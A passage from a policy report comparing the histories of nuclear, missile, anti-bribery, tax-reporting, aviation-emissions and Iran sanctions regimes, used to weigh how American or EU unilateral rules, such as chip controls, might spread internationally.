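Brazil bought its first power reactor from an American company. In 1974 the United States stopped guaranteeing enriched uranium to new foreign customers, and Brazil looked for a supplier that would let it make its own fuel. The next year West Germany agreed to build eight reactors over fifteen years and to transfer the technology for the whole uranium cycle, including enrichment. *A verification cotton between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025), a history based on Brazilian, Argentine and German archives, describes the pressure other governments put on Brazil and West Germany. Under a 1976 agreement Brazil let the IAEA inspect everything it built with German help. The enrichment method Brazil received, an experimental jet nozzle, never became competitive, and only one of the eight reactors has entered service.

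Brazil's military government meanwhile ran a secret nuclear programme that was not subject to any inspection. By 1987 it had enriched uranium. The armed forces also prepared what appeared to be a nuclear test site at Serra do Cachimbo in the Amazon, and former military ministers said publicly that Brazil would have a bomb by 1990. Bandarra thinks the programme's aims were mostly peaceful, though prestige and suspicion of Argentina also played a part. Safeguards on the German imports did not cover the most important work, because Brazil did it without those imports.

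Brazil's first directly elected president after the dictatorship, Fernando Collor, threw a spadeful of lime into the Cachimbo site in September 1990 and closed the secret programme. Better relations with Argentina seem to explain the closure more than pressure from suppliers does, although Germany adopted the full-scope condition that same year. The two countries had been growing closer since 1979, when they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river. Brazil quietly helped Argentina in its 1982 war with Britain, after which both armies worried less about each other and more about powers from outside the region. Civilians took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and within months the two presidents had set up a joint nuclear commission.

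Foreign suspicion influenced the inspection system that Argentina and Brazil built. Argentina proposed mutual inspections in 1985 partly to give the world "sufficient guarantees" without joining the NPT. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had suggested a similar arrangement in 1977, but the Carter administration dismissed it. Brazil probably gave up the military option because of democratisation and the end of its rivalry with Argentina, but the suppliers' demands better explain why it then let outsiders verify that it had done so.

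### An inspection agency shared with Argentina

Experts from Brazil and Argentina spent about a year drafting a common system of accounts for nuclear material. They first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but realized that if either side found something amiss, the two governments would be in direct conflict. So in 1991 the two countries created an independent body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). One Brazilian expert likened it to cotton packed between two crystals. The agency also protected both countries from the IAEA, whose inspections they suspected might lead to industrial espionage.

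The IAEA still gained access through a full-scope safeguards agreement, which it signed with Brazil, Argentina and ABACC in December 1991 and which took effect in March 1994, according to Dias (2024). Brazil brought Latin America's treaty on a nuclear-weapon-free zone into force that May. In 1995 it passed a law on sensitive exports and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the missile suppliers' group. It joined the NSG in 1996 and the NPT, which it had rejected for thirty years, in 1998.

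ABACC borrows engineers from the Argentine and Brazilian national programmes instead of employing career inspectors, and sends each country's engineers to inspect the other's sites (Dunlap 2022, *ABACC to the future*). In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections at 77 facilities, on a budget of about $5 million a year. The arrangement has lasted through left-wing and right-wing governments in both countries and several changes of US president, which suggests real acceptance.

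Brazil accepts inspection but has declined to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol, a later agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Since June 2011 the NSG has recognised the four-party agreement as giving equivalent guarantees in political terms, according to a Brazilian policy document on the Cyber Policy Portal. The suppliers adjusted their rule for a buyer that already had a working institution.

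### Russian engines for Indian rockets

Seven Western governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit exports of rockets able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with the parts and know-how for them. The MTCR is not a treaty and has no penalties of its own, but American law imposes them. According to a State Department announcement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States must punish both the seller and the buyer in sales of such technology between countries outside the group.

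India's space agency, ISRO, wanted a cryogenic engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and can lift heavy communications satellites. According to Frontline, an ISRO team recommended in a fifteen-volume report in the early 1980s that India develop one, and money for a laboratory came in 1986. To save time, the government looked for a proven engine in the United States, France and elsewhere, a minister later told parliament (Lok Sabha, *Cryogenic Engine*, 2000). ISRO agreed to buy five engine stages, and the technology to build more, from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos.

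In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both agencies, banning licensed exports to them, imports from them and government contracts with them. The deal was between a Russian seller and an Indian buyer, but a second statement held by FAS records that all the MTCR partners had found it inconsistent with their guidelines. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar, who thought the deal "clearly violated" the guidelines and expected Moscow to give in, but found that nobody at ISRO would listen.

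Moscow gave in and supplied seven engines without the technology under a new contract, according to Thakur (2014). The American objection reportedly also had commercial motives, Thakur adds. ISRO began building its own cryogenic stage in 1994. The first to fly failed in 2010, and the next succeeded in January 2014. Ghoshal, in *India's GSLV Mark III*, describes the technology as "delayed by two decades".

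The sanctions do not account for all of that delay. Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* blames them in part, but also describes how the authorities accused Nambi Narayanan, a leading propulsion engineer, of spying. Indian courts later cleared him. The Wire notes that ISRO had set aside its own earlier effort in favour of a foreign partner, so it had less of its own work to build on when the partner withdrew.

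The sanctions also delayed the wrong technology, if their purpose was to keep long-range missiles from India. The Wire argues that a cryogenic engine makes a poor weapon because it takes days to fuel and mount. India's long-range missiles burn solid fuel, and in 2012 India tested one with a range of over 5,000 kilometres, two years before its cryogenic engine first worked. American officials had some grounds for suspicion, because India had built its first Agni missile around the bottom stage of a satellite launcher, though that stage also burned solid fuel.

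The United States had also wanted India to change its policy. In March 1994 an Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1994) that Washington had set three preconditions for lifting the sanctions. India had to stop importing the production technology, assure Russia that it would use the engines only to launch satellites, and commit, as national policy, to missile export controls in line with the MTCR. The sanctions lapsed on schedule that May. In the following decade, when the United States had something valuable to offer, India pledged to follow the MTCR's guidelines.

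### An exception for India

India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) recounts that in July 2005 President George W. Bush announced he would "work to achieve full civil nuclear energy cooperation with India". Congress agreed to exempt India from the full-scope condition. Under the U.S. Code, the president first had to submit India's plan for separating civil from military sites, its safeguards agreement with the IAEA and a report on progress towards an Additional Protocol. India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and kept the other eight and its weapons sites closed to inspectors.

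After heavy American lobbying, the NSG's 45 members waived their own rule for India on 6 September 2008. India repeated its promise not to test again and pledged to follow the group's guidelines when it exported. In 2010 the United States gave India advance consent to reprocess American-origin fuel, consent it had previously given only to Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community, according to Harvey's *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications*.

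Supporters of the waiver argued that India had never signed the NPT, had not passed weapons technology to others, and would now open more reactors to inspection than before. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. They also thought the waiver was unfair to countries, including Brazil, that had given up the option of building nuclear weapons to get the same trade.

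The United States changed its position largely for strategic reasons. It wanted India as a counterweight to China, and American nuclear laws stood in the way. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one, though the comparison is imperfect because the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme had sold its secrets to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The controls gave Washington something to offer India, but 34 years of them had not forced India to give in. By 2008 India was so short of uranium that its reactors were running at roughly half their capacity.

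India then joined three of the four main control groups: the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods, in 2018. China has kept it out of the fourth, the NSG, arguing that India has not signed the NPT. India had already passed a law on weapons-related exports in 2005 and had been aligning its control lists with those of the groups. It has largely accepted the rules as an exporter, but as a buyer it has never accepted inspection of all its sites, the condition that Congress tried to impose through Tarapur.

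### Miller's study of threats that worked

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that American pressure worked best when the threat of sanctions deterred governments from starting a nuclear weapons programme. A study confined to countries that resisted for years, as India and Brazil did, could miss these cases because no sanctions were imposed. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that made American sanctions on countries seeking nuclear weapons much more likely. Governments that relied on American trade, aid or protection could see what they would lose and chose not to start a programme. Those that went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions on them usually failed.

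Miller tested this on a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and on a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He developed the work in a 2018 book, which four scholars reviewed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *ISSF Roundtable XI-9*. He measures a country's dependence by its trade with the United States, the American economic and military aid it receives, and the American troops stationed there. Miller finds that dependent states became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after 1976, as expected if the threats deterred them. This result holds whether or not his model accounts for NPT membership. Once a programme was under way, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. Yet nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple did in the decades that followed, according to Brown University's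 *Nicholas Miller*.

The reviewers mostly found this convincing but raised other explanations. Matthew Fuhrmann suggested that Miller's dividing line of 1976 might reflect the effects of the NPT, which took effect in 1970 and could have changed expectations even among non-members. Julia Macdonald noted that the NSG was formed at about the same time as the American laws. Jayita Sarkar doubted that the policy was as firm as Miller believes, given Carter's waivers for Tarapur and Washington's tolerance of Pakistan's programme while it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

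There have been so few new programmes that statistics can hardly separate these causes. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence because both relied on American protection and stopped their programmes, but they are also the cases least like India and Brazil. India depended little on the United States and continued its programme. Brazil's secret enrichment work continued through the 1980s, when the threat of sanctions was already credible, although nobody can say how much further it would have gone without that threat. Dalton (2026) judges efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons "remarkably effective" overall but lists India among the exceptions, since its ambitions mostly predated the international rules.

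Miller has since added, in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), that a threat deters only if the target believes it can avoid punishment by showing restraint. He thinks Washington has weakened that belief, notably by backing the 2011 air campaign that overthrew Libya's government after it had given up its weapons programmes, and by reimposing sanctions on Iran in 2018 while Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. India, meanwhile, received nuclear fuel without giving up its nuclear weapons. A government comparing these cases would struggle to tell what conduct the United States rewards.

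## Bribery, bank accounts and aircraft emissions: three unilateral rules that led to multilateral ones

American law required nuclear buyers to open all their sites to inspectors fourteen years before the supplier countries adopted the rule as a group. Outside the security field, an American law on bribery took twenty years to become an international convention, and an American law on bank accounts took four to become an international standard. A European charge on airlines led to a global scheme after eight years, though a much weaker one. These three rules required foreign companies to stop doing something, report something or pay for something, and did not deny anyone a technology. That is closer to what a rule on AI safety would do than to what a chip control does.

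### A law against foreign bribes

In the mid-1970s more than 400 American companies admitted making questionable payments, many of them to foreign officials. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977, which makes it a crime to bribe a foreign official to win or keep business. The Act applies to Americans and American companies, foreign companies whose shares trade on American exchanges and, since 1998, any foreigner who carries out part of a bribery scheme in the United States. Prosecutors have argued that a payment passing through a New York bank can count as carrying out part of the scheme there.

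For twenty years hardly any other country had such a law, and Germany and France even let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income. American companies complained that they were losing contracts to rivals who could still pay bribes. Critics of the Act wanted Congress to relax it or to get other developed countries to copy it, according to *Pattern or Paranoia* (2026), a law article. In 1988 Congress asked the president to seek an agreement through the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention followed in December 1997. It obliges each member to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Law360's *Foreign Countries Have Strong Foundation To Fill FCPA Void* (2025) counts 46 members, each with its own version of the American law.

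So far this fits the convergence hypothesis. But the United States had put little legal pressure on foreign companies before the international agreements. Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) notes that prosecutions became common only afterwards. Most governments therefore accepted the rule first and saw the United States punish their companies later, as Japan did with Toshiba.

Brazil joined the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention in 2000 and is one of eight members from outside the OECD. India, China and the Gulf monarchies have not joined. An Indian bill to outlaw foreign bribery reached parliament in 2011 but lapsed.

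Members review one another's laws and enforcement in a working group, and the United States undergoes the same review. The OECD (2025) follow-up to the latest review of the United States covers both successes and setbacks. One setback was a case that prosecutors dropped after discovering that investigators had not shared evidence that might have helped the defence.

### Did American prosecutions make other governments enforce?

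By 2012, nine of the ten companies that had paid the largest settlements under the Act were foreign, according to *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (Farrell, 2012). They included Siemens and Daimler of Germany and Alcatel-Lucent of France. The only American company was KBR. Together, the ten had paid nearly $3.2 billion.

*The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) was the first statistical test of whether these cases changed what other governments did. It compared American actions against foreign companies with enforcement by those companies' home governments over time. With other variables held constant, the odds that a country would bring its first case were twenty times greater if the United States had already acted against one of its companies. Farrell concludes that many governments pass a bribery law but don't use it until the United States prosecutes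 their companies.

The paper's abstract describes the effect as "twenty times more likely", but the twentyfold increase is in the odds, not the probability. If a country had a 2 per cent chance of bringing its first case in a given year, multiplying the odds by twenty would raise that chance to about 29 per cent, which is still a huge increase but less than the 40 per cent the abstract's wording implies.

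The apparent effect of American cases on enforcement by a company's home government may not be real, however. Acorn and Allen, in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, point out that a country whose companies export a lot to corrupt markets will have more bribery to prosecute. That could lead to more cases both in the United States and at home, without either country's prosecutors influencing the other's. When Acorn and Allen control for such exports, an American case no longer significantly predicts enforcement by the home government, whether in its first case or in later ones. The version published in *International Studies Quarterly*, *A Re-Appraisal of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention* (2024), uses a model that allows for repeated cases and finds no evidence of a lasting rise in enforcement.

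The re-test is more reliable for the average country because it accounts for an obvious common cause that the 2011 estimate left out. But the convention has only a few dozen countries, so the re-test could easily miss a moderate effect, and some countries' histories do suggest American influence. American authorities began investigating the Brazilian aircraft maker Embraer in 2010, and in 2014 Brazilian prosecutors charged eight of its employees over bribes in the Dominican Republic. That year the French engineering company Alstom agreed to pay $772 million in the United States. In 2016 France created an anti-corruption agency and allowed its prosecutors to settle with companies. A government that prosecutes its own companies keeps more of the money and more control over the evidence. When Airbus paid €3.6 billion in 2020 to settle with France, Britain and the United States, France received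 more than half.

France also resented the pressure. In 2019 the Gauvain report, commissioned by the French government, described American use of the Act as economic warfare, mainly against European companies (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026, *FCPA Enforcement*). Some evidence supports this suspicion. *The Political Economy of Anti-Bribery Enforcement* (Cohen and Li, 2024) found that the probability of American action against foreign companies rises by over 21 per cent before US Senate elections, and that these cases tend to be weaker. It found no matching rise for companies based in the senators' own states.

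### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in enforcement of the FCPA, banning new investigations unless the attorney general approved them. His administration called past enforcement "overexpansive and unpredictable" and harmful to American competitiveness, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. Under guidelines issued on 9 June, the Justice Department resumed enforcement but focused on cases that protect American companies' interests, according to The Race to the Bottom's *A New Day for Foreign Bribery Cases* (2025). National Law Review's *Life Without Most FCPA* (2025) interprets the guidelines as putting foreign targets first, and reported no new cases so far that year.

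The convention forbids members to let "national economic interest" influence their enforcement, so the new guidelines seem to conflict with it. Transparency International (2025), the anti-corruption group, raised its concerns with the OECD working group before that body's March meeting. The International Bar Association's *Trump’s ‘America First’ stamp on foreign bribery enforcement* reports that two former chairs of the working group and a former OECD official who oversaw the convention's drafting wrote to the attorney general. The working group can publicly criticise a member but cannot force it to prosecute.

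Other members did not abandon the convention. In March 2025 British, French and Swiss prosecutors set up a joint anti-corruption task force. Other countries also have some experience, since agencies from 62 countries had helped with successful American cases over the previous decade, by Law360's count. But helping an American prosecutor is easier than running an investigation alone, and the convention has always depended heavily on American cases. Its members' laws stayed in place after the change of government in Washington, but so far no country has replaced the United States as its main enforcer.

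### Bank accounts

In 2009 the Swiss bank UBS paid $780 million to settle American charges that it had helped clients hide accounts from the tax authorities. The next year Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires banks and other financial institutions everywhere to find accounts held by Americans and report them to the US government. If a bank refuses, anyone paying it interest, dividends or certain other income from the United States must withhold 30 per cent. A bank in Mumbai that refused would lose $3 million on $10 million of interest from American bonds, even if it had only a handful of American customers.

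Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' secrecy or data protection laws. In 2012 the US Treasury and five European governments worked out a solution. Under the most common type of agreement, banks report to their own tax authority, which passes the data to Washington, and the United States treats those banks as compliant. More than a hundred jurisdictions eventually made this or a similar type of agreement. Brazil signed in 2014, India, Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates in 2015, and Saudi Arabia in 2016.

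The agreements also made a wider system cheaper to build, because banks that had software to look for American customers could look for French or Indian ones too. The same five European governments announced a pilot exchange among themselves in 2013, and the G20 group of large economies backed automatic exchange that September. In 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, which is based largely on the FATCA agreements. Under the standard, banks report the accounts of customers who are tax residents of other participating countries, and each year governments send one another the balances, the income and the names of the people behind certain companies. The standard has no 30 per cent penalty. The Global Forum, a large body hosted by the OECD whose members include India, Brazil and the Gulf states, checks whether governments comply.

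India began exchanging data in 2017, in the first wave, and Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates followed in 2018. More than a hundred jurisdictions now take part. India and the Emirates joined for different reasons. Indian governments had long promised voters that they would find untaxed "black money" held abroad, and the standard gave them account data they could not otherwise get. The Emirates had no personal income tax and little use for such data, but their banks needed access to dollars, and they wanted to keep their financial centres off other countries' blacklists.

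The United States never joined the standard. It has agreed to give India and Brazil some data in return, chiefly on interest and other American income paid to their residents, but not account balances or the real owners of shell companies. A Brazilian can therefore hide a company-owned account more easily in the United States than in Switzerland. The Treasury asked Congress for the power to collect and share more, but Congress did not grant it.

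Bank account reporting is the strongest of the three cases for the convergence hypothesis. Governments built the reporting systems under American pressure, but they now use them to tax their own residents and would have reason to keep doing so even if Congress repealed FATCA.

### The airline charge and the Delhi declaration

Under the EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS), companies must hand in an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU reduces the total number of allowances over time. In 2008 the EU decided to include aviation from 2012. The requirement would cover the whole distance of any flight to or from a European airport, whatever the airline's nationality. For a flight from Delhi to London, Air India would have to hand in allowances even for emissions over Central Asia.

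Airlines were to receive most of their allowances free at first, so the charge would have added little to fares. Foreign governments objected mostly to the EU's claim to regulate emissions outside its airspace. But the EU's highest court upheld the measure. The South Centre (2013), a policy organisation of developing countries, interpreted the ruling as approving unilateral rules with effects beyond EU territory.

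In September 2011 India invited non-EU members of the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body, to a meeting in Delhi. Twenty-one states signed a *Joint Declaration* there calling the EU's plan "inconsistent with applicable international law". The signatories included India, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, as well as the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The United States may also have helped draft the declaration. Transport & Environment (2011), a campaign group that supported the plan, found that the document's file data listed the author as "FAA", the initials of the American aviation regulator. ICAO's council adopted the Delhi group's paper on 2 November, according to the American business aviation association NBAA (2011).

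The opponents then went beyond declarations. China forbade its airlines to take part in the EU scheme without permission and held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and India told its airlines not to send the EU their emissions data. In November 2012 the United States passed a law allowing its transport secretary to bar American airlines from complying. Thirty years earlier, Britain had similarly ordered its companies to ignore the American pipeline ban.

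That same month the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by charging only flights within Europe while ICAO negotiated a global measure. *EU Aviation between Crisis and Climate Policy* (Brazzola, 2026) attributes the retreat chiefly to pressure from China and the United States. The EU made the exemption for other flights temporary, so the charge could return if the talks failed. In 2016 ICAO agreed on the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The Kyoto Protocol had given ICAO the task of dealing with aviation emissions in 1997, but ICAO had reached no such agreement before the EU threatened to act alone, so the threat probably hastened this one.

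CORSIA began in 2021 with 88 volunteer states. From 2027 it will have 134, according to ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026). Participation will then be compulsory for any state that had more than 0.5 per cent of the world's international air traffic in 2018, and for the states with the most traffic that together made up 90 per cent of the total. Least developed countries, small island developing states and landlocked developing countries are exempt unless they volunteer.

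Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates were among the first states to volunteer for CORSIA. India, Brazil and China stayed out of both voluntary phases, but the rules bring them in for the first time in 2027 (Aslam, 2026, *The Airline Industry Has a $3 Billion Carbon Problem*). India is preparing, and in July 2026 its aviation minister reviewed plans to blend 1 per cent sustainable fuel into jet fuel from 2027 (*India Reviews Sustainable Aviation Fuel Readiness for CORSIA*, 2026).

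### How much weaker CORSIA is

The ETS limits total emissions and makes airlines pay for every tonne. CORSIA has no limit, and airlines buy credits only for the part of the industry's emissions above 85 per cent of the 2019 level. The credits come from projects that claim to cut emissions elsewhere.

For the routes covered in 2024, the baseline was about 305.5 million tonnes, according to GreenAir News, a trade publication. If airlines emitted 360 million tonnes on those routes in a later year, the excess would be 54.5 million tonnes, or about 15 per cent of the total, so an airline that emitted 100 tonnes would have to buy credits for 15. Brazzola gives prices of $10 to $22 for a credit and €66 to €93 for an EU allowance. At those prices, the airline would pay $150 to $330 under CORSIA. Under the ETS, which no longer gives airlines free allowances, it would pay €6,600 to €9,300 for the same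 100 tonnes, at least twenty times as much.

Airlines have also handed in very few credits under CORSIA so far. They needed none for 2021 to 2023, because the pandemic kept emissions below the baseline then in force, and they have until January 2028 to hand in credits for 2024 to 2026. Brazzola estimates that the scheme now covers only about 60 per cent of international aviation emissions.

In July 2026 the European Commission concluded that CORSIA was still too weak. Its *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) proposes charging flights leaving Europe for destinations within 5,000 kilometres of its central hub. Airlines could deduct what they pay under CORSIA. After a review in 2032, the charge could shrink again if CORSIA proves effective, or extend to all departing flights if it doesn't.

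GreenAir News reports that the radius, measured from Frankfurt and applied from 2029, includes Istanbul and Dubai but excludes the United States, China, India and Brazil. Brazzola thinks the Commission left out American and Chinese routes because charging them would do the most geopolitical damage. Aoife O'Leary, who runs the environmental group Opportunity Green, complained that North Africa would have to pay while the longest and most polluting routes would be exempt.

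ICAO opposes the EU plan because it would duplicate CORSIA. At an ICAO conference in Montréal, Saudi Arabia, backed by Kuwait, Qatar and Egypt, demanded that CORSIA remain the only scheme for international flights (Corry, 2026, *Middle Eastern states oppose EU aviation emissions plan*). Fifteen years after Delhi, the Gulf states are defending a multilateral rule, but mainly to avoid a stricter unilateral one.

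### Where a chip rule differs

The table shows how far four middle powers have gone into these arrangements.

| | Anti-bribery convention | FATCA agreement signed | First data exchange under the reporting standard | Takes part in CORSIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Not a member | 2015 | 2017 | From 2027 |
| Brazil | Member since 2000 | 2014 | 2018 | From 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | Not a member | 2016 | 2018 | Since 2021 |
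| United Arab Emirates | Not a member | 2015 | 2018 | Since 2021 |

All four joined the exchange of bank data, the arrangement backed by the harshest penalty. The penalty cannot fully explain why they joined, because it enforces only the reporting of American accounts. The standard also offered governments something they wanted, at little cost once FATCA had made banks adapt. A chip rule is backed by a comparable threat, the loss of access to the best chips. But it offers the Brazilian or Malaysian government much less, because the main benefit, keeping computing power from China, goes to the United States.

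Bribery and tax evasion were also crimes at home in most countries before the United States asked anyone to act on them abroad. By contrast, governments disagree about whether Chinese companies should be able to buy chips, and a government that regards China as a good customer has little reason of its own to police the ban.

Reciprocity also helps a rule spread, though the country that starts the rule need not offer much of it. The bank-account reporting standard spread without the United States because the other members had data to give one another. Under American chip rules, a Malaysian company applies to BIS for a licence, but Malaysia has no say in what American companies do with their chips. Other governments could exchange information about suspicious buyers, but that would be useful only to governments that want to stop them.

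Finally, each of the three rules was taken up by a body outside the government that started it. ICAO suited the Delhi signatories because they already belonged to it and had votes there. The OECD was less neutral, which may partly explain why India stayed out of the bribery convention, but its tax forum admitted non-members on an equal footing. Chip controls are run by BIS, an agency of one government. Wassenaar, the obvious existing body to take them over, includes India but not Brazil or the Gulf states, and because it works by consensus, Russia can block changes to its lists.

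Rules on AI safety would have better prospects on most of these counts. A government that agreed to report serious accidents would receive other countries' reports in return, which it could want regardless of its view of China. Pressure for such rules could also come from outside Washington, since the EU's AI Act already binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe. But the global rules might be much weaker than the unilateral ones that prompted them. The EU got a global scheme for aircraft emissions only by accepting one that costs airlines a small fraction of what its own would have.

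## Sanctions on Iran and Russia: oil, banks and re-exported electronics

Governments joined the exchange of bank data partly because it helped them collect their own taxes. Secondary sanctions offer third countries much less. India gains little when Iran sells less oil, and the United Arab Emirates gains little when Russia runs short of microchips. The sanctions on Iran and Russia therefore show fairly well what the threat of losing American business achieves by itself. Most large companies complied, including some whose governments had forbidden them to, but hardly any governments other than American allies adopted the rules as their own.

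### Permission to buy less Iranian oil

Buyers of Iranian oil pay through Iran's central bank. The US defence budget act for 2012 required the president to close or restrict the American accounts of foreign banks that did significant business with that bank. The act exempted banks from any country that had "significantly reduced" its purchases of Iranian oil. According to *Iran Oil Sanctions Exceptions Ended* (Katzman, 2019), the State Department reviewed each exemption every 180 days, and a country had to cut its purchases by about 20 per cent each time to keep it. A country that started at 300,000 barrels a day could buy 240,000 after the first cut and about 123,000 after the fourth.

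India received its first exemption on 11 June 2012, along with six other economies, according to a statement by Secretary of State Hillary Clinton in The Iran Primer. The act did not define a significant reduction. A group of senators suggested 18 per cent by value, while India's oil ministry thought 15 per cent would be enough. India cut its imports by 29 per cent in the first year, according to a ministry memo reported by Firstpost. The ministry then realised that this would count against India, because the next cut would be measured from a lower level. It wanted to use a baseline of 309,000 barrels a day, the level a 15 per cent cut would have allowed, instead of actual imports, which were about 258,000 by the same calculation.

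India also changed how it paid. Its central bank stopped settling trade with Iran through a regional clearing house in Tehran, and the two countries agreed to settle about half of the oil bill in rupees. The rupees went into accounts at UCO Bank, a state-owned Indian bank that had little American business to lose. From February 2013, US law required a similar arrangement for every exempted buyer. The money had to stay in the buyer's country, where Iran could spend it only on that country's goods. Banks that paid for Iranian oil in any other way lost the exemption, according to *Do the section 504 modifications of the TRA restrict any other dealings*, a notice from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The rule helped Indian rice exporters because Iran could not easily spend its rupees elsewhere. But Iran could not spend them as fast as it earned them, and India still owed it $6.5 billion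 when sanctions eased in 2016.

American officials treated all this as agreement. In 2013 the diplomat Wendy Sherman thanked India for its leadership, "including their imposition of sanctions", RTTNews reported. But India's stated policy was to follow UN sanctions, not those of individual countries, and its import figures fit that policy better than they fit Sherman's praise. India bought about 320,000 barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2011 and averaged 190,000 from 2014 to 2016. After the nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, India raised its purchases to 620,000 by May 2018 and as many as 800,000 that July.

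The United States had left the agreement that May, and its oil sanctions returned in November. Eight buyers, including India and China, received exemptions, which Washington ended on 2 May 2019. India's reported purchases from Iran then fell to zero, and its officials said they would find other suppliers. Chinese officials said they would go on buying, and at the end of 2021 China was still taking about 600,000 barrels a day. India's big refiners borrowed dollars and sold fuel abroad, so they had more to lose from defying the sanctions than the small private refineries that took much of China's Iranian oil.

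After a provisional peace deal with Iran, the United States issued a 60-day licence on 22 June 2026 that again allowed trade in Iranian oil (Congressional Research Service, *Iran*, 2026). Sharma, in *US Iran Oil Sanctions Waiver* (2026), thought Indian refiners were still unlikely to buy directly, and the United States revoked the licence on 7 July. Indian refiners had returned to Iran in 2016, when sanctions relief rested on an agreement among seven governments, but a licence from one government was a poor basis for ordering cargoes that take weeks to arrange.

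### The port at Chabahar

Besides oil, India wanted a trade route through Iran to Afghanistan and Central Asia, because Pakistan does not let Indian goods cross its territory. In 2016 India agreed to invest $500 million in the Iranian port of Chabahar and links to it. When sanctions returned in 2018, the United States exempted the port because it would help rebuild Afghanistan. Such an exemption protects a project from American penalties but does not oblige banks or crane manufacturers to take part, and India did little work at the port until late 2020.

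In May 2024 India signed a ten-year contract to run a terminal at Iran's Chabahar port. The United States withdrew the port's sanctions exemption in September 2025, then granted a conditional waiver that ended on 26 April 2026. By then India had paid the full $120 million it owed under the contract, according to ANI's *India Engages Stakeholders on Chabahar Port Amid US Sanctions* (2026). It had also committed $250 million in credit, as the news agency IANS reported in *Chabahar Terminal Unharmed, India Seeks Waiver Path Forward* (2026).

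India has since tried to reduce its role at Chabahar port without giving up its claim. Free Press Journal's *India, Iran Discuss Chabahar Port Plan Amid US Sanctions Uncertainty* reported that Indian negotiators were seeking an interim arrangement with Iran's ports authority, with a legal assurance that India could return once sanctions ended. In October, *India’s ambitions hostage to geopolitics* (Chandra, 2026) described India's use of the port as on hold, even though Iran had just finished part of the railway meant to connect the port to the Afghan border. Here the Indian government itself complied with the sanctions, since the project was its own, while saying openly that it meant to return.

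### Europe forbids its companies to obey

The European Union opposed the American sanctions of 2018 more openly than India did. On 7 August 2018 it extended its "blocking statute" of 1996 to cover the revived sanctions on Iran. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, the statute bars European companies from complying with the listed American laws unless the Commission permits it, requires European courts to ignore foreign judgments based on those laws, and allows companies to sue for damages.

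European companies left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total gave up a gas project worth nearly $5 billion, and Siemens took no new Iranian business. Greece and Italy stopped importing Iranian oil in late 2018, although both had American exemptions. The statute obliges companies to tell the Commission when the American laws hurt them, but the Commission received only 63 notifications in 31 months, 28 of them about Iran. Many of the complaints concerned other European companies, such as banks that blocked payments or suppliers that ended contracts. The true number of cases was surely higher, since companies that had complied with the American laws had little reason to report themselves.

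One dispute reached the EU's highest court after Telekom, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, cut off the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian state bank's German branch. Deutsche Telekom earned about half its turnover in the United States. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021), a company may end such a contract without giving a reason, but if the circumstances suggest that it was obeying American law, it has to prove that it wasn't. But the court also held that a national court should not restore the contract if that would cause the company disproportionate economic loss, so the statute is weakest for the companies most exposed to American pressure.

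Companies also risked much smaller penalties for breaking the statute than for breaking US sanctions. Germany can fine a company up to €500,000 for breaking the statute, while the French bank BNP Paribas paid the United States almost $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments for Sudan, Iran and Cuba. A general ban on obeying US sanctions also leaves companies free to say that Iran no longer interests them. In 1982, by contrast, Britain and France ordered particular companies to deliver particular compressors, so everyone could see whether they obeyed. Brazilian banks faced the same dilemma in 2025, when the United States sanctioned a judge of Brazil's supreme court.

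### A payment channel with no euros in it

Britain, France and Germany also tried to let companies trade with Iran without a bank willing to handle the payments. In January 2019 they founded INSTEX, a state-owned clearing company. If a German firm sold medicine to Iran and an Italian firm bought Iranian pistachios for the same amount, the Italian firm would pay the German one through INSTEX. An Iranian counterpart would arrange the matching payment in Iran, so no money would enter or leave the country.

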